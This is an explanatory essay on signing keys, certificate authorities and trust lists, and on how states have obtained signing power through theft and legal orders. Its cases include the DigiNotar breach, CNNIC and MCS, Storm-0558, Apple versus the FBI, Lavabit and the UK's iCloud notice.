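# Who controls signing keys, and how states can use attestation systems for censorship and control

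## Signatures, certificates and roots of trust

A digital signature is a string of digits that a computer calculates from a message and a secret key, and that anyone can check with a matching public key. Browsers use digital signatures to tell a bank's website from an imitation. Phones and computers use them to report what software they run, some cameras attach them to photographs, and several proposals for governing AI would have chips use them to report their own use, limit it or permit it. All of these checks depend on a small set of keys and a list of whose keys to trust. Whoever holds the keys or keeps the list therefore has power over everyone who relies on the checks, and states have sought that power through theft, legal orders and decrees.

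### Keys and signatures

To sign messages, a person or machine first generates a key pair, which consists of two linked numbers. The signer keeps one secret (the private key) and publishes the other (the public key). The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies, describes how to sign and verify a message with these keys. The signer runs the message through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. A sound hash function is one-way, meaning that nobody can feasibly find a message that produces a given hash, and collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same hash. The signer then computes the signature from the hash and the private key. To verify it, the recipient hashes the message again and uses the public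 key to test whether the signature matches the new hash. The test fails if anyone has changed even one character of the message since it was signed.

RSA, a widely used signature scheme, shows how a public key can check a signature that only the private key can make. In a small example, the signer multiplies two primes, 3 and 11, to get 33. The public key is 33 together with the exponent 3, and the private key is 33 together with the exponent 7. (The exponent 7 works because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20.) To sign a message whose hash is 4, the signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 16. This remainder is the signature. The verifier computes 16³ = 4,096 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, matching the hash. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private exponent, so real systems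 use enormous numbers. They also add padding.

Cook's *New RSA number factored* discusses the factoring of an 862-bit number and puts the strength of a key that size at 74 bits, against 107 bits for a 2,048-bit key, the recommended minimum. Each bit of strength doubles the work, so the minimum key is more than eight billion times harder to break. Careless key generation can eliminate that margin. Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) describes real keys with regular blocks of zeros in the public number, a flaw that lets an attacker factor them. Some of these keys were in certificates for large organisations, including Yahoo. A large quantum computer would threaten RSA more generally, and in 2024 the US government approved two replacement standards, which NIST says should resist such machines. But an attacker who can steal a private key, or order its owner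 to use it, doesn't need to factor the public number.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact message, but not that the message is true. A signature that a thief makes with a stolen key is also valid, because the calculation involves only the key and the message. "Key holder" here therefore means whoever can produce valid signatures with a given private key, whether or not they are its rightful owner. The signature alone does not reveal who the signer is. NIST points out that anyone can generate a key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States.

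### Certificates, chains and trust lists

A certificate is a small signed file that ties a public key to its owner's name. It also contains a serial number, start and end dates, and the name of the issuer. The issuer, called a certificate authority (CA), is the organisation that signs the certificate.

For a website the name is a domain, such as bank.example, and usually the CA checks only that the applicant controls that domain. Such certificates make up 95% of those in public certificate logs, according to *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026). They tie a key to a domain but do not show what the site contains or who runs it, as Aas (2015) pointed out in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*. Aas was executive director of the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, a CA that issues certificates free of charge. According to the security company Netcraft, a fraudster can therefore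 get a valid certificate automatically, before uploading the fake login page that would reveal the fraud.

A browser cannot store the public key of every CA, so CAs certify one another. A root CA signs a certificate for an intermediate CA, and the intermediate CA signs the bank's certificate. A browser that already holds the root's public key can use this chain to verify the certificate of a bank it has never contacted.

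A root CA signs its own certificate because there is no higher authority to sign it. Anyone with a laptop could do the same, so a root is trusted only if it is on a trust list, the list of roots that a browser, device or checking tool accepts. More generally, a root of trust is a key, or the hardware holding it, that a verifier accepts without further proof and uses as the basis for trusting other keys. The technical standard for checking certificate chains, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), calls such a root a "trust anchor" and treats it as an input supplied before the checking begins. It states that "the selection of a trust anchor is a matter of policy". The procedure is the same whichever root is supplied. It can establish whether a chain reaches that root, but a person or organisation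 has to decide which roots to accept.

Hardly any users could judge the many CAs themselves. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) explains that browser makers therefore keep a list of trusted CAs for them, through bodies called root programs that decide which CAs to add or remove.

### Expiry and revocation

A certificate can stop being trustworthy when a company sells its domain, an employee leaves or a thief copies a key. Browsers stop accepting a certificate after its expiry date, and a CA can revoke it, declaring it invalid, before then. In the method that Cooper and colleagues describe, the CA publishes a signed list of the serial numbers it has revoked, perhaps hourly or weekly, and the verifier is supposed to fetch a recent copy. The verifier can also query an online service about a single certificate.

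Revocation works badly in practice. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers, lists the reasons. Status servers get overloaded, queries slow pages down or time out, and CAs do not always revoke certificates within the time the rules require, which in some cases is 24 hours. Expiry depends only on the date in the certificate and the browser's clock, so the Forum voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a website certificate in stages from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. According to Stanford University IT, the limit has been 200 days for certificates issued since 15 March 2026.

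Shorter lifetimes protect visitors from outdated certificates, but they also make sites depend on their CAs more often. At 47 days, a site needs about eight certificates a year, and the same ballot requires CAs to repeat the domain check whenever the last one is more than ten days old. A CA could cut a site off within a few weeks by refusing the next renewal, without revoking the current certificate.

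### A bank connection, honest and intercepted

Suppose a customer types the address of bank.example into a browser.

1. The browser contacts the server, which sends the bank's certificate and the certificate of the intermediate CA that signed it.
2. The browser searches its trust list for the root that issued the intermediate CA's certificate, and finds it.
3. Using the root's public key, the browser checks the signature on the intermediate CA's certificate. It confirms that the certificate belongs to a CA and is within its dates, and it may check for revocation.
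4. Using the intermediate CA's public key, the browser checks the bank's certificate in the same way. It also compares the name in the certificate with the address the customer typed.
5. The server signs some data unique to this connection with the bank's private key, and the browser checks the result against the public key in the certificate. Certificates are public and anyone can copy one, so this step is what shows that the server really has the key.
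6. The two sides agree on encryption keys and the page opens without a warning.

Suppose an internet provider, or a government agency with equipment at one, wants to read or change the encrypted traffic between a browser and the bank by posing as each to the other. This interceptor does not have the bank's private key, so it generates its own key pair and obtains a certificate that binds its public key to the name bank.example. The certificate can come from any CA on the browser's trust list, even one on another continent that has no dealings with the bank. The CA might issue it through carelessness, under orders, or because an intruder has broken into its systems.

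When the customer connects, the interceptor answers in the bank's place and sends this certificate. The browser finds the issuing CA's root on its list. The signatures are genuine, the dates are current, no certificate has been revoked, and the name is bank.example. In step 5 the interceptor signs the connection data with its own private key, and the signature matches the public key in the certificate because that key is also the interceptor's. The page opens without a warning. Meanwhile the interceptor has opened a second connection to the real bank, posing as the customer, and passes traffic between the two connections. It can read the password and alter the payment.

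The browser shows no warning because the certificate passes its checks. It tests whether the chain ends at any root on the list, and has no general way to determine which CA the bank uses. Tolley, Morse and Crandall write in *Beyond OS Trust Stores* that state interception requires no broken cipher or software bug, only a position on the network and a certificate that the customer's software accepts. Companies openly use the same technique to inspect their employees' traffic, after adding a company root to the office computers.

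Some safeguards make such interception harder. An application can accept only particular keys for a particular site, a practice called pinning. A CA's own certificate can limit the names for which it may issue certificates, though the standard makes this optional. The broadest safeguard is the transparency log, a public, append-only record of certificates that helps people notice misuse of a key. The log's operator signs a promise to add a new certificate within a fixed time, typically up to 24 hours, and monitoring services search the logs and alert the owners of the names they find. A bank might therefore discover the false certificate within a day or two, but by then the interceptor may have collected many passwords. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) adds that this safeguard works only if the logs involved are not colluding with the CA.

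### The same structure in devices and photographs

Website certificates are one example of a general arrangement in which someone signs a claim, a verifier checks the signature against a trust list, and a relying party decides how to act on the result.

In remote attestation, a device proves to a distant party what hardware and software it is running by sending a signed report. The signing key usually sits in protected hardware, and the verifier accepts the signature because the manufacturer has vouched for that hardware.

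Content provenance is signed information attached to a media file about who or what made the file and how it was changed. The main technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A viewer's software checks the signature against a list of accepted signers.

| | Website certificates | Remote attestation | Content provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | This key belongs to this domain | This device runs this hardware and software | This camera, program or publisher made or edited this file |
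| Signer | A CA | The device, with its manufacturer vouching for it | The camera, program or publisher |
| Verifier | The browser | A checking service | A checking tool |
| Relying party's choice | Open the page or stay away | Grant, limit or refuse access | Publish, label, hide or ignore the file |

The resemblance is limited, because a false certificate can let an interceptor read private messages, while a false provenance signature only makes a doctored photograph look genuine. But all three systems have the same positions, each with its own powers.

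### What the holders of keys and lists can do

A key holder can sign true statements, as a CA routinely does, or false ones, like the one the interceptor needed. It can also refuse to sign, which leaves a site, device or photographer with no signature to show, and it can revoke what it has already signed.

List keepers, who decide which roots are on a trust list, seldom deal with individual sites, but they have power over the key holders. They can add a root, which lets its holder vouch for any name on the web, or remove one, which makes every certificate that depends on it useless to their users.

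The remaining power is to make a valid signature a condition of service. It may belong to a relying party, the maker of the software, or a legislature that gives orders to both. Such a condition can turn a refused signature from an inconvenience into exclusion. In 2015, Aas argued that once encrypted connections became the norm on the web, a site would need a certificate to exist there, and CAs that judged content would become "gatekeepers for online speech and presence." Aas had an interest in this argument, since policing content would have burdened a free, automated CA like Let's Encrypt, but the reasoning holds up. Let's Encrypt initially refused certificates to sites that Google had flagged as dangerous, and it stopped checking in January 2019.

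A longer list of trusted CAs makes interception easier and exclusion harder. Interception takes only one compliant CA, which vouches falsely for the interceptor. Denying a site any certificate requires every CA on the list to refuse it, and Aas observed that even criminals could shop around. If the list has only one root and a state controls it, the state can both intercept traffic and exclude sites.

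### Authenticity and permission

Checking authenticity, which means finding out whether a claim comes from the key it appears to come from, is different from granting permission, which means deciding what someone may do. A reader who verifies that a newspaper's key signed its photograph is checking authenticity, and can still look at unsigned photographs and decide whether to believe them. A bank whose systems accept only computers that produce an acceptable attestation is granting permission, and the owner of a rejected computer cannot use the service.

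The standard architecture for remote attestation, set out in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, has separate policies for judging the evidence and for acting on the verdict. The verifier applies the first and the relying party applies the second, and different people may write them. The paper compares one version of the process to a passport system, in which an agency issues the document and an immigration desk separately decides whether to let the traveller in.

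Operators can easily turn a signature check from advice into a requirement, often by changing a setting. When a browser warns about a bad certificate but lets the user continue, the check is only advice. When the browser refuses to open the page at all, as happens if the site requires browsers to use encryption, a valid certificate is a condition of entry. Under this kind of rule, called default refusal, anything without a valid signature is blocked, hidden or denied service. In the bank example from Birkholz and colleagues, the bank's system might refuse to deal with any machine "not known to be in a good state." That includes a clean machine whose manufacturer is missing from the verifier's trust list, as well as one full of malware.

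## Stolen and misused signing keys: DigiNotar and later cases

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and used its keys to issue false certificates for Google, Skype, the CIA and dozens of other names. For most of August someone used one of these certificates to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The Dutch security company Fox-IT investigated, first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch government. Its two reports describe in unusual detail how an interceptor gets a certificate that browsers accept.

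### How the intruder reached the keys

DigiNotar protected its keys well against physical theft. *Black Tulip*, Fox-IT's final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins et al., 2012), describes an inner room that staff entered through interlocking doors, using a hand scan and a PIN. The keys were stored in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures on request and never releases a key unencrypted. To activate a key, an employee had to insert a smartcard and enter another PIN.

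The network was much weaker. On 17 June 2011 the intruder got into two public web servers that ran outdated software with known holes. A file on one of them held login details for a database server in the office network, and the intruder broke into that server next. On 1 July the intruder reached the part of the network that held the CA servers. These had no direct connection to the internet, so the intruder operated them by remote desktop, through tunnels over the port normally reserved for encrypted web traffic. According to Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), all the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password opened them all. The password was weak enough to guess by brute force.

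That left the smartcards. DigiNotar kept no record of when its staff had inserted them, but some of its CAs published revocation lists automatically. A CA has to sign each list, so the keys of those CAs must have been active all the time. Anyone who controlled a server with an active key could get a genuine signature by sending the module a request, so the intruder never needed to take a key out of the locked room.

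The intruder first tried to issue certificates on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July, with a certificate covering every address under google.com. By 20 July the intruder had made at least 531. Of these, 344 had a website name on them, and many were duplicates. Hoogstraaten and colleagues list only 46 different website names, with 25 certificates for www.cia.gov alone. The other 187 bore the names of root CAs such as VeriSign and Thawte. News coverage, including IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, mistakenly reported 531 certificates for 344 domain names. None of the certificates that Fox-IT recovered had the attribute that would have allowed it to issue further certificates.

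Nobody knows how many fraudulent certificates the intruder issued, because the logs were stored on the CA servers, where the intruder had full control and deleted records. Fox-IT found the serial number of the Google certificate used in Iran only in a deleted database file. The firm concluded that the intruder could have abused every CA key DigiNotar managed except the one for card payments, whose smartcard had reportedly stayed in a vault.

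### Silence and discovery

On 19 July a routine automated check, which had been out of order, started working again and flagged certificates that matched no customer record. DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates at once and more over the next eight days. It hired an outside security firm, and by the end of the month it believed the matter closed. It told neither the browser makers nor the government, although its contract for government certificates obliged it to report serious incidents. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) complains of six weeks' silence, during which false certificates for Mozilla's own add-ons site were among those that DigiNotar had quietly revoked. (A letter from two ministers to parliament, in the Dutch government's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011) series, puts the detection a month earlier, on 19 June. Mozilla's six weeks and Fox-IT's final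 timeline both fit July.)

DigiNotar had missed the fraudulent google.com certificate because its management software no longer had a record of it. Large-scale use of the certificate in Iran began on 4 August. Just over three weeks later, a Gmail user in Iran reported on a Google help forum that Chrome was rejecting Google's certificate. Google had pinned its own sites in its Chrome browser, so Chrome did not accept a google.com certificate from just any CA. If the interceptor had impersonated only Yahoo or Skype, Chrome would probably not have rejected the certificate.

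Germany's computer emergency team passed the report to its Dutch counterpart on 29 August, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate that evening. It first had to create a second certificate with the same serial number, because its software could not revoke a certificate it had no record of.

The estimate of 300,000 comes from the logs of DigiNotar's revocation server, which recorded the internet address of each intercepted browser that checked the certificate's status. Under the standard of the time, a CA's server answered "good" for any serial number the CA had not revoked, even one missing from its records. DigiNotar's server therefore answered "good" for the false Google certificate 654,313 times, to 298,140 different addresses. Hoogstraaten and colleagues warn that the address count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address, one person can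 use several, and some old browsers never check a certificate's status. About 95% of the requests came from Iran. A sample of the rest came mainly from proxies, VPN servers and exit points of Tor, an anonymity network, all of which people in Iran could have been using.

The interceptor could have collected passwords and the cookies that keep a user logged in, then read years of stored mail and reset passwords on other services. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, cites a security researcher's claim in the press that activists died because of the delay, but offers no evidence for it.

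### Who was behind it

There is good evidence that the intruder was Iranian. On one CA server the intruder had left a script containing the phrase "Janam Fadaye Rahbar", which Prins translates as "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader". The same phrase had turned up in March 2011, after a break-in at partners of Comodo, another CA, produced nine false certificates. The intruder usually worked through proxies, but once connected for a few seconds without the usual proxy and exposed the IP address of a home broadband subscriber in Iran. Someone had also used that address to test a false Yahoo certificate. The first three status requests for the Google certificate came from another Iranian address linked to the DigiNotar break-in, five days before the mass interception began.

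In September someone calling himself ComodoHacker claimed both break-ins. He said he was 21 and wanted to punish the Dutch government for the conduct of its soldiers at Srebrenica in 1995, according to IEEE Spectrum. He also published a small program signed with the private key of the Google certificate used in Iran. Only someone with access to that key could have made the signature, so he was either the intruder or in close contact with the intruder. *DigiNotar (2011)*, De Tomas Colatin's entry in a reference work on international cyber law, names an independent Iranian hacker as the suspected actor.

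This evidence doesn't show who ran the interception. Hoogstraaten and colleagues deliberately use different words for the person who broke into DigiNotar and whoever attacked the Iranian users. Fox-IT thought the attacker most likely fed false answers to the servers that translate website names into numerical addresses. These answers expire, which would explain why the traffic repeatedly surged and collapsed. An outsider can sometimes plant them without a provider's help, although the attack reached customers of 143 networks, which might suggest that the state or the internet providers helped. Fox-IT said it could not be sure of the method without detailed knowledge of Iran's infrastructure.

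The choice of victims points more strongly to the state, though it falls well short of proof. A government that wants to watch its opponents has an obvious use for the mail of several hundred thousand Iranians, while a man with a grievance against the Netherlands has little use for it. When a member of parliament asked the Dutch government whether it would confront Iran, the government replied that it was still investigating who was involved.

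### Why the Netherlands could not simply drop DigiNotar

Since no one could list all the false certificates, the only safe remedy was to stop trusting DigiNotar. Microsoft removed two DigiNotar roots from its trust list on 29 August, and Mozilla acted the same week. But DigiNotar also issued certificates for Dutch public services, under a root that belonged to the Dutch state. Mozilla agreed to exempt these at the government's request.

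The exemption rested on a weak assurance. The Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie, which later reviewed the crisis, records that DigiNotar told the government's emergency team on 30 August that the break-in had affected only its own-brand certificates. On 2 September Fox-IT reported that the intruder had also taken over the server that issued the government certificates. Investigators never found a false government certificate, but they could not explain two serial numbers on that server. That weekend the state withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and took over its operations, and Mozilla ended the exemption. For several days, Firefox users worldwide had trusted a compromised CA at the request of the Dutch government, the CA's largest dependant. On Mozilla's public bug tracker, a developer asked colleagues to reword a comment in the code, "By request of the Dutch government", because it implied that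 they had yielded to pressure.

By then the government's difficulty was that its own systems depended on DigiNotar. The trade magazine CIO reported that DigiNotar certificates protected DigiD, the login that citizens used for tax and other services, and the data links of the vehicle registry. Police forces, insurers and every other organisation connected to the registry had to change certificates at the same moment or the links would fail. A person who sees a browser warning can telephone instead, but two computers that no longer accept each other's certificates stop exchanging data. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review by the government's audit service, found that officials had no overview of how many DigiNotar certificates each public body held or which processes relied on them.

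Microsoft was about to release an update that would block every DigiNotar certificate. *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* (Forstrom, 2011) announced that the company would delay the update in the Netherlands for a week at the Dutch government's "explicit request". Dutch users could still install it by hand, and users in other countries, including Iran, would get it on schedule. *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (DutchNews, 2011) relays a newspaper report that most government sites had nearly gone offline.

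The damage was modest. A later letter in the Dutch government's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011) series mentions trouble at the online counters of a few municipalities and says that the bar association had gone back to exchanging paper documents with the courts. Some organisations blocked Microsoft's update to gain more time. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, and it took until November to revoke most of the remaining public certificates. Even then, the tax administration kept its own certificates after adding safeguards and accepting the remaining risk.

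DigiNotar was a small CA that had issued 57,956 certificates in the Netherlands, according to CIO. ENISA points out that Comodo, which had about a quarter of the world market, might have been too large to remove.

### India, CNNIC and Microsoft

Powerful signing keys later fell into the wrong hands in other ways. In July 2014 Google found false certificates for several of its domains, issued by India's National Informatics Centre, a government agency. The centre held intermediate CA certificates under the root of India's Controller of Certifying Authorities. Microsoft had that root on the Windows trust list, so many programs that used the list would have accepted the false certificates. Firefox used its own list, which did not include the Indian root. Chrome used the Windows list but would have rejected the false certificates for Google's sites because of its pins. The Controller said it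 knew of four false certificates and that someone had compromised the centre's issuing process. Google said it knew of others. Google then restricted the Indian root in Chrome to a short list of Indian domains.

In the 2015 case, the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which manages China's .cn domain, issued an intermediate CA certificate to MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company, on the understanding that MCS would use it only for domains it had registered. MCS installed the private key in a proxy of the kind companies use to inspect their employees' traffic, and the proxy generated certificates for Google's sites without any break-in. Google saw no sign of wider abuse. But any browser that trusted CNNIC's root and had no pins for Google's sites would have accepted the certificates, even outside MCS's network.

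In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that the US government links to China, used a stolen Microsoft key to sign access tokens, which certify that a user has already logged in. A mail server that receives a valid token opens the mailbox without asking for a password. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in its checks, its business and government mail systems also accepted tokens signed with it. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that reviewed the case in 2024, counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims, including the US commerce secretary. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department noticed the intrusion in its own logs. Microsoft could not tell the Board how or when the group had obtained the key.

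DigiNotar, CNNIC and Microsoft had no apparent wish to spy on anyone, but that did not protect the people whose mail was exposed. A signature made by a thief or in breach of a contract passes the same check as one made by the key's owner. The risk therefore depends on who else could come to use a key and how much the key can do, as well as on whether its owner is trustworthy.

### Security or design?

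These cases can all be seen as security failures that call for better security, and competent administrators could have prevented much of what went wrong. At DigiNotar, Prins found no antivirus software on the servers he examined, no secure central logging, and malicious programs that ordinary antivirus software could have caught. Microsoft had left a seven-year-old key working, and the Board concluded that the Microsoft intrusion was preventable.

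But someone has to know which key holders are competent, and the Dutch system for finding out did not work. Independent auditors examined DigiNotar every year against the European standard for CAs, and it passed. Dirkx found that the government bodies responsible for oversight relied heavily on those auditors, who never made surprise visits. Even Microsoft, one of the best-resourced technology companies, had a key stolen and did not find out how, so good security makes theft less likely but does not make it a remote possibility.

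The objection also doesn't explain why a break-in at a small Dutch company endangered Gmail users in Iran. ENISA faults DigiNotar's security but also blames the design. Browsers at the time trusted about 600 CAs, and each could sign for any website, so an attacker could pick the weakest. Better passwords at DigiNotar would have stopped this intruder, but the other CAs would have been no more secure, and each could still have signed for any website. The MCS case is harder still to describe as poor security alone, since CNNIC gave MCS the power to sign for any site and relied on a promise about how MCS would use it.

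Security thus affects how likely a key is to fall into the wrong hands, while the more harm a key can do there depends on how the system is designed. Google's restriction after the Indian case did not protect the agency's servers, but anyone who broke into them again could no longer produce a certificate that Chrome would accept for a site outside the listed Indian domains. Transparency logs, which browsers came to require largely because of DigiNotar, do not limit what a key can sign, but they make it harder to use one secretly.

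## Legal orders that force a key holder to sign

The intruder at DigiNotar needed weeks to reach the CA's keys. A government with legal power over a CA could order it to make the same signatures, and there would be no break-in to discover. In compelled signing, a legal order forces a key holder to sign something it would not otherwise sign. The holder keeps the key and makes each signature itself, so it at least knows what it has signed.

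Governments also order key holders to disclose the key itself, which gives the government a copy it can use as often as it likes without the owner's knowledge. Other orders require a company to build or keep the ability to meet later requests, for instance by holding its customers' encryption keys. Such an order may never mention signatures, but the company may have to send out signed software to comply.

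### False certificates on demand

A year before the DigiNotar break-in, Soghoian and Stamm described in *Certified Lies* how a government could order a CA to issue a false certificate. They assumed that the CA could not refuse a lawful order. The CA already has the equipment and only has to skip the check that the applicant controls the domain. The government could ask for one certificate per website, but they thought it would more likely demand an intermediate CA certificate, which would let it issue certificates for any site without going back to the CA. At the time, Microsoft trusted 264 root CAs, Apple 166 and Firefox 144.

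Some governments had their own CA on these lists. Soghoian and Stamm expected them to avoid using it for interception, because anyone who found the false certificate could trace it to the government. A certificate from a private company would be less incriminating.

They argued that forcing a CA to issue a certificate is most useful against foreign services, which a government cannot order to cooperate. A US agency that wants the records of an American bank's customer can simply order the bank to hand them over. But if an American executive reads Gmail in a Finnish hotel, the Finnish authorities have no power over Google or its American CA. They could, however, order a Finnish CA to issue a certificate for Gmail and then use it to intercept the hotel's connection.

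Soghoian and Stamm had no direct evidence that any government had done this, but they had a sales brochure from an Arizona company called Packet Forensics. In October 2009 one of them attended an invitation-only surveillance conference in Washington, where the company was selling a four-square-inch device for intercepting encrypted traffic. According to the brochure, government users could import a legitimate key, obtained "potentially by court order", or generate "look-alike" keys. When a journalist from Wired called, the company's spokesman denied that the product worked as advertised. The next day he said that the technology was nothing special and was meant for law enforcement.

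Blaze, a computer security researcher, thought the products looked mature enough to suggest that such surveillance was already common. His inference goes further than the brochure does. The device would work just as well with a certificate from a hacked CA, so its sale does not show that any CA had received a legal order.

As a defence, Soghoian and Stamm wrote CertLock, a Firefox add-on that remembered which country each site's CA was in and warned the user if the country changed. It ignored a change of CA within one country because they reasoned that a government able to compel one domestic CA could compel them all. They argued that even a customer who knew nothing about CAs would wonder why a bank in Iowa suddenly had a certificate from Latvia. CertLock could not help if the site's usual CA was already in the spying government's country. Big banks in Pakistan, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia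 used American CAs, so their customers would have had no warning of American interception. Soghoian and Stamm advised sites to use a CA in the country where they store their data, so that only one government could compel the CA or demand the data.

Transparency logs have since filled much of this gap, because they expose false certificates from any country. But a government that needs only a few hours of someone's traffic may not mind being discovered afterwards.

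### Apple and the FBI

The best-known order of this kind concerned the work iPhone of Syed Rizwan Farook, who took part in an attack that killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI had a warrant to search the phone, and the county, which owned it, had consented. But the phone was locked with a four-digit passcode and might erase its data after too many wrong guesses. An iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed, so even if the FBI had written a version without these protections, the phone would have rejected it.

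*Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 2016) required Apple to disable the phone's automatic erasure, let the FBI submit passcodes electronically and remove any delay that the software added between guesses. A computer could then have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes. The court suggested that Apple supply a "signed iPhone Software file" that would run in the phone's temporary memory and contain the phone's unique identifier, so it would work only on that phone. Changing the identifier would have invalidated the signature.

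The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work. *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (United States Attorney for the Central District of California, 2016) called the order modest because it covered one phone and, by Apple's estimate, might take as few as six employees two weeks. Apple (2016) replied that the Act only fills gaps in court procedure and that Congress had so far refused to require such software. It also denied that the case was about one phone, quoting FBI director James Comey, who had told Congress that the question went "far beyond phones or far beyond any case."

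The government was right that the file would not have worked on a second phone. But Apple was right that the order could lead to similar orders for other phones. Once Apple had written the software, it could have changed the identifier and signed a new copy with little effort, and prosecutors elsewhere would have had a precedent to cite. The government argued in its brief that the court should ignore the cumulative burden of future orders, an approach that makes each order look small no matter how many there are.

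Apple also argued that the order violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Apple, argued that writing and signing code are both speech. The government replied that the order compelled conduct, "the removal of barriers from Farook's iPhone", and affected speech only incidentally, East Idaho News reported in *U.S. pushes back against Apple*.

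The government's answer is fairly persuasive for the iPhone, where the signature mainly serves to make the phone accept the software and hardly anyone reads it. It would be weaker for a CA, whose certificates make factual claims. Soghoian and Stamm pointed out that a US order to issue a false certificate would make the CA "affirmatively lie". Apple's signature would have been truthful, since the software would have come from Apple.

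No court settled the matter. On 21 March 2016, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party might be able to unlock the phone (Choi, 2017). A week later it reported that it had the data. The magistrate judge then cancelled the order and dismissed both sides' motions as moot (Pym, 2016, *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*). In February a magistrate judge in New York had refused a similar request about another iPhone, but that ruling did not bind courts in California.

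### Lavabit

During the dispute, the government hinted that it could demand Apple's source code and electronic signature. It said it had not done so because it thought Apple would find that "less palatable", PhoneArena's *Government threatens to force Apple to turn over iOS source code* reported. With the signing key, the FBI could have approved its own software for any iPhone. The blog emptywheel interpreted the government's brief as a threat to give Apple "the Lavabit treatment".

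Lavabit was an encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users, among them Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about US surveillance in 2013. That summer the FBI obtained an order to monitor one account. When Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, did not cooperate, a federal court ordered him to hand over the private keys that protected every customer's connection. Levison first supplied them as a printout in tiny type. The judge then imposed a fine of $5,000 a day until the FBI had a usable copy, and within days Levison surrendered the keys and shut down the service. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014, mainly because Levison had not raised his legal objections properly in the lower court, and did not decide whether the government may demand such keys.

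The court had authorised surveillance of one account, but the keys would have worked for every account, so customers would have had to trust the FBI to filter out everyone else's data. The file in the Apple case had a built-in limit, and Apple would have known about every further use because each one would have needed a new signature.

### The British notice to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the home secretary give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with investigations. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received one concerning iCloud, its online storage service. By default Apple holds the keys to its customers' iCloud data and can decrypt it if legally required to. Customers who turn on Advanced Data Protection keep the keys to most of this data on their own devices, where Apple cannot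 reach them. Apple withdrew the feature in the UK that February.

The British government wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's legal challenge secret, but the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, refused in April 2025. In August, the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. In October, the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order, which covered only UK users according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026). The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed a second in July 2026.

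On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, despite the government's argument that confirmation would harm national security. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the judges inferred that the government had authorised press briefings about the notice, so an official statement would tell hostile actors little that was new. The judges have not published the notice's content or decided whether it is lawful. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), wrote that the parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

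New UK users still cannot turn on Advanced Data Protection. Apple says existing users will have to turn it off themselves, but it had set no deadline by the time of the ruling. If Apple had to recover their keys without their help, it would probably need to send their devices a signed software update, so the capability order would in effect require Apple to sign that update.

A government spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain an ability it has used to help the police for years (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). However, Apple does not have that ability for customers with Advanced Data Protection, a feature whose purpose is to keep Apple from having it.

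### The same order from a court and from a ministry

A company under the rule of law may still be an unsafe key holder, because other states where it operates may be able to make it sign without persuading a judge. For example, a court in a democracy could order a phone maker to sign a file that unlocks a murder suspect's phone. In another country, the security ministry could serve the same kind of order on the company's local subsidiary to unlock a journalist's phone.

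Signing a file for a journalist's phone is technically no different from signing one for a suspect's. The company changes the identifier in the file and signs it with the same key, and the journalist's phone accepts the signature. The subsidiary may not have access to the key, but the ministry can threaten the subsidiary's staff or sales until headquarters signs.

The institutions around the two orders differ. The California order was public, so Apple's customers, security officials and Congress could argue about it, whereas a ministry could forbid the subsidiary to tell anyone. Democracies can be secretive too. The British government kept its notice officially secret for almost two years, and two US legislators told an independent tribunal that the government had barred Apple from discussing the details with Congress. The tribunal eventually overruled the government on secrecy, but the ministry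 may face no such body.

The court's order also gave Apple five business days to object, and Apple's objection forced the government to defend its reasoning before a judge. An appeal achieves nothing if the ministry controls the courts.

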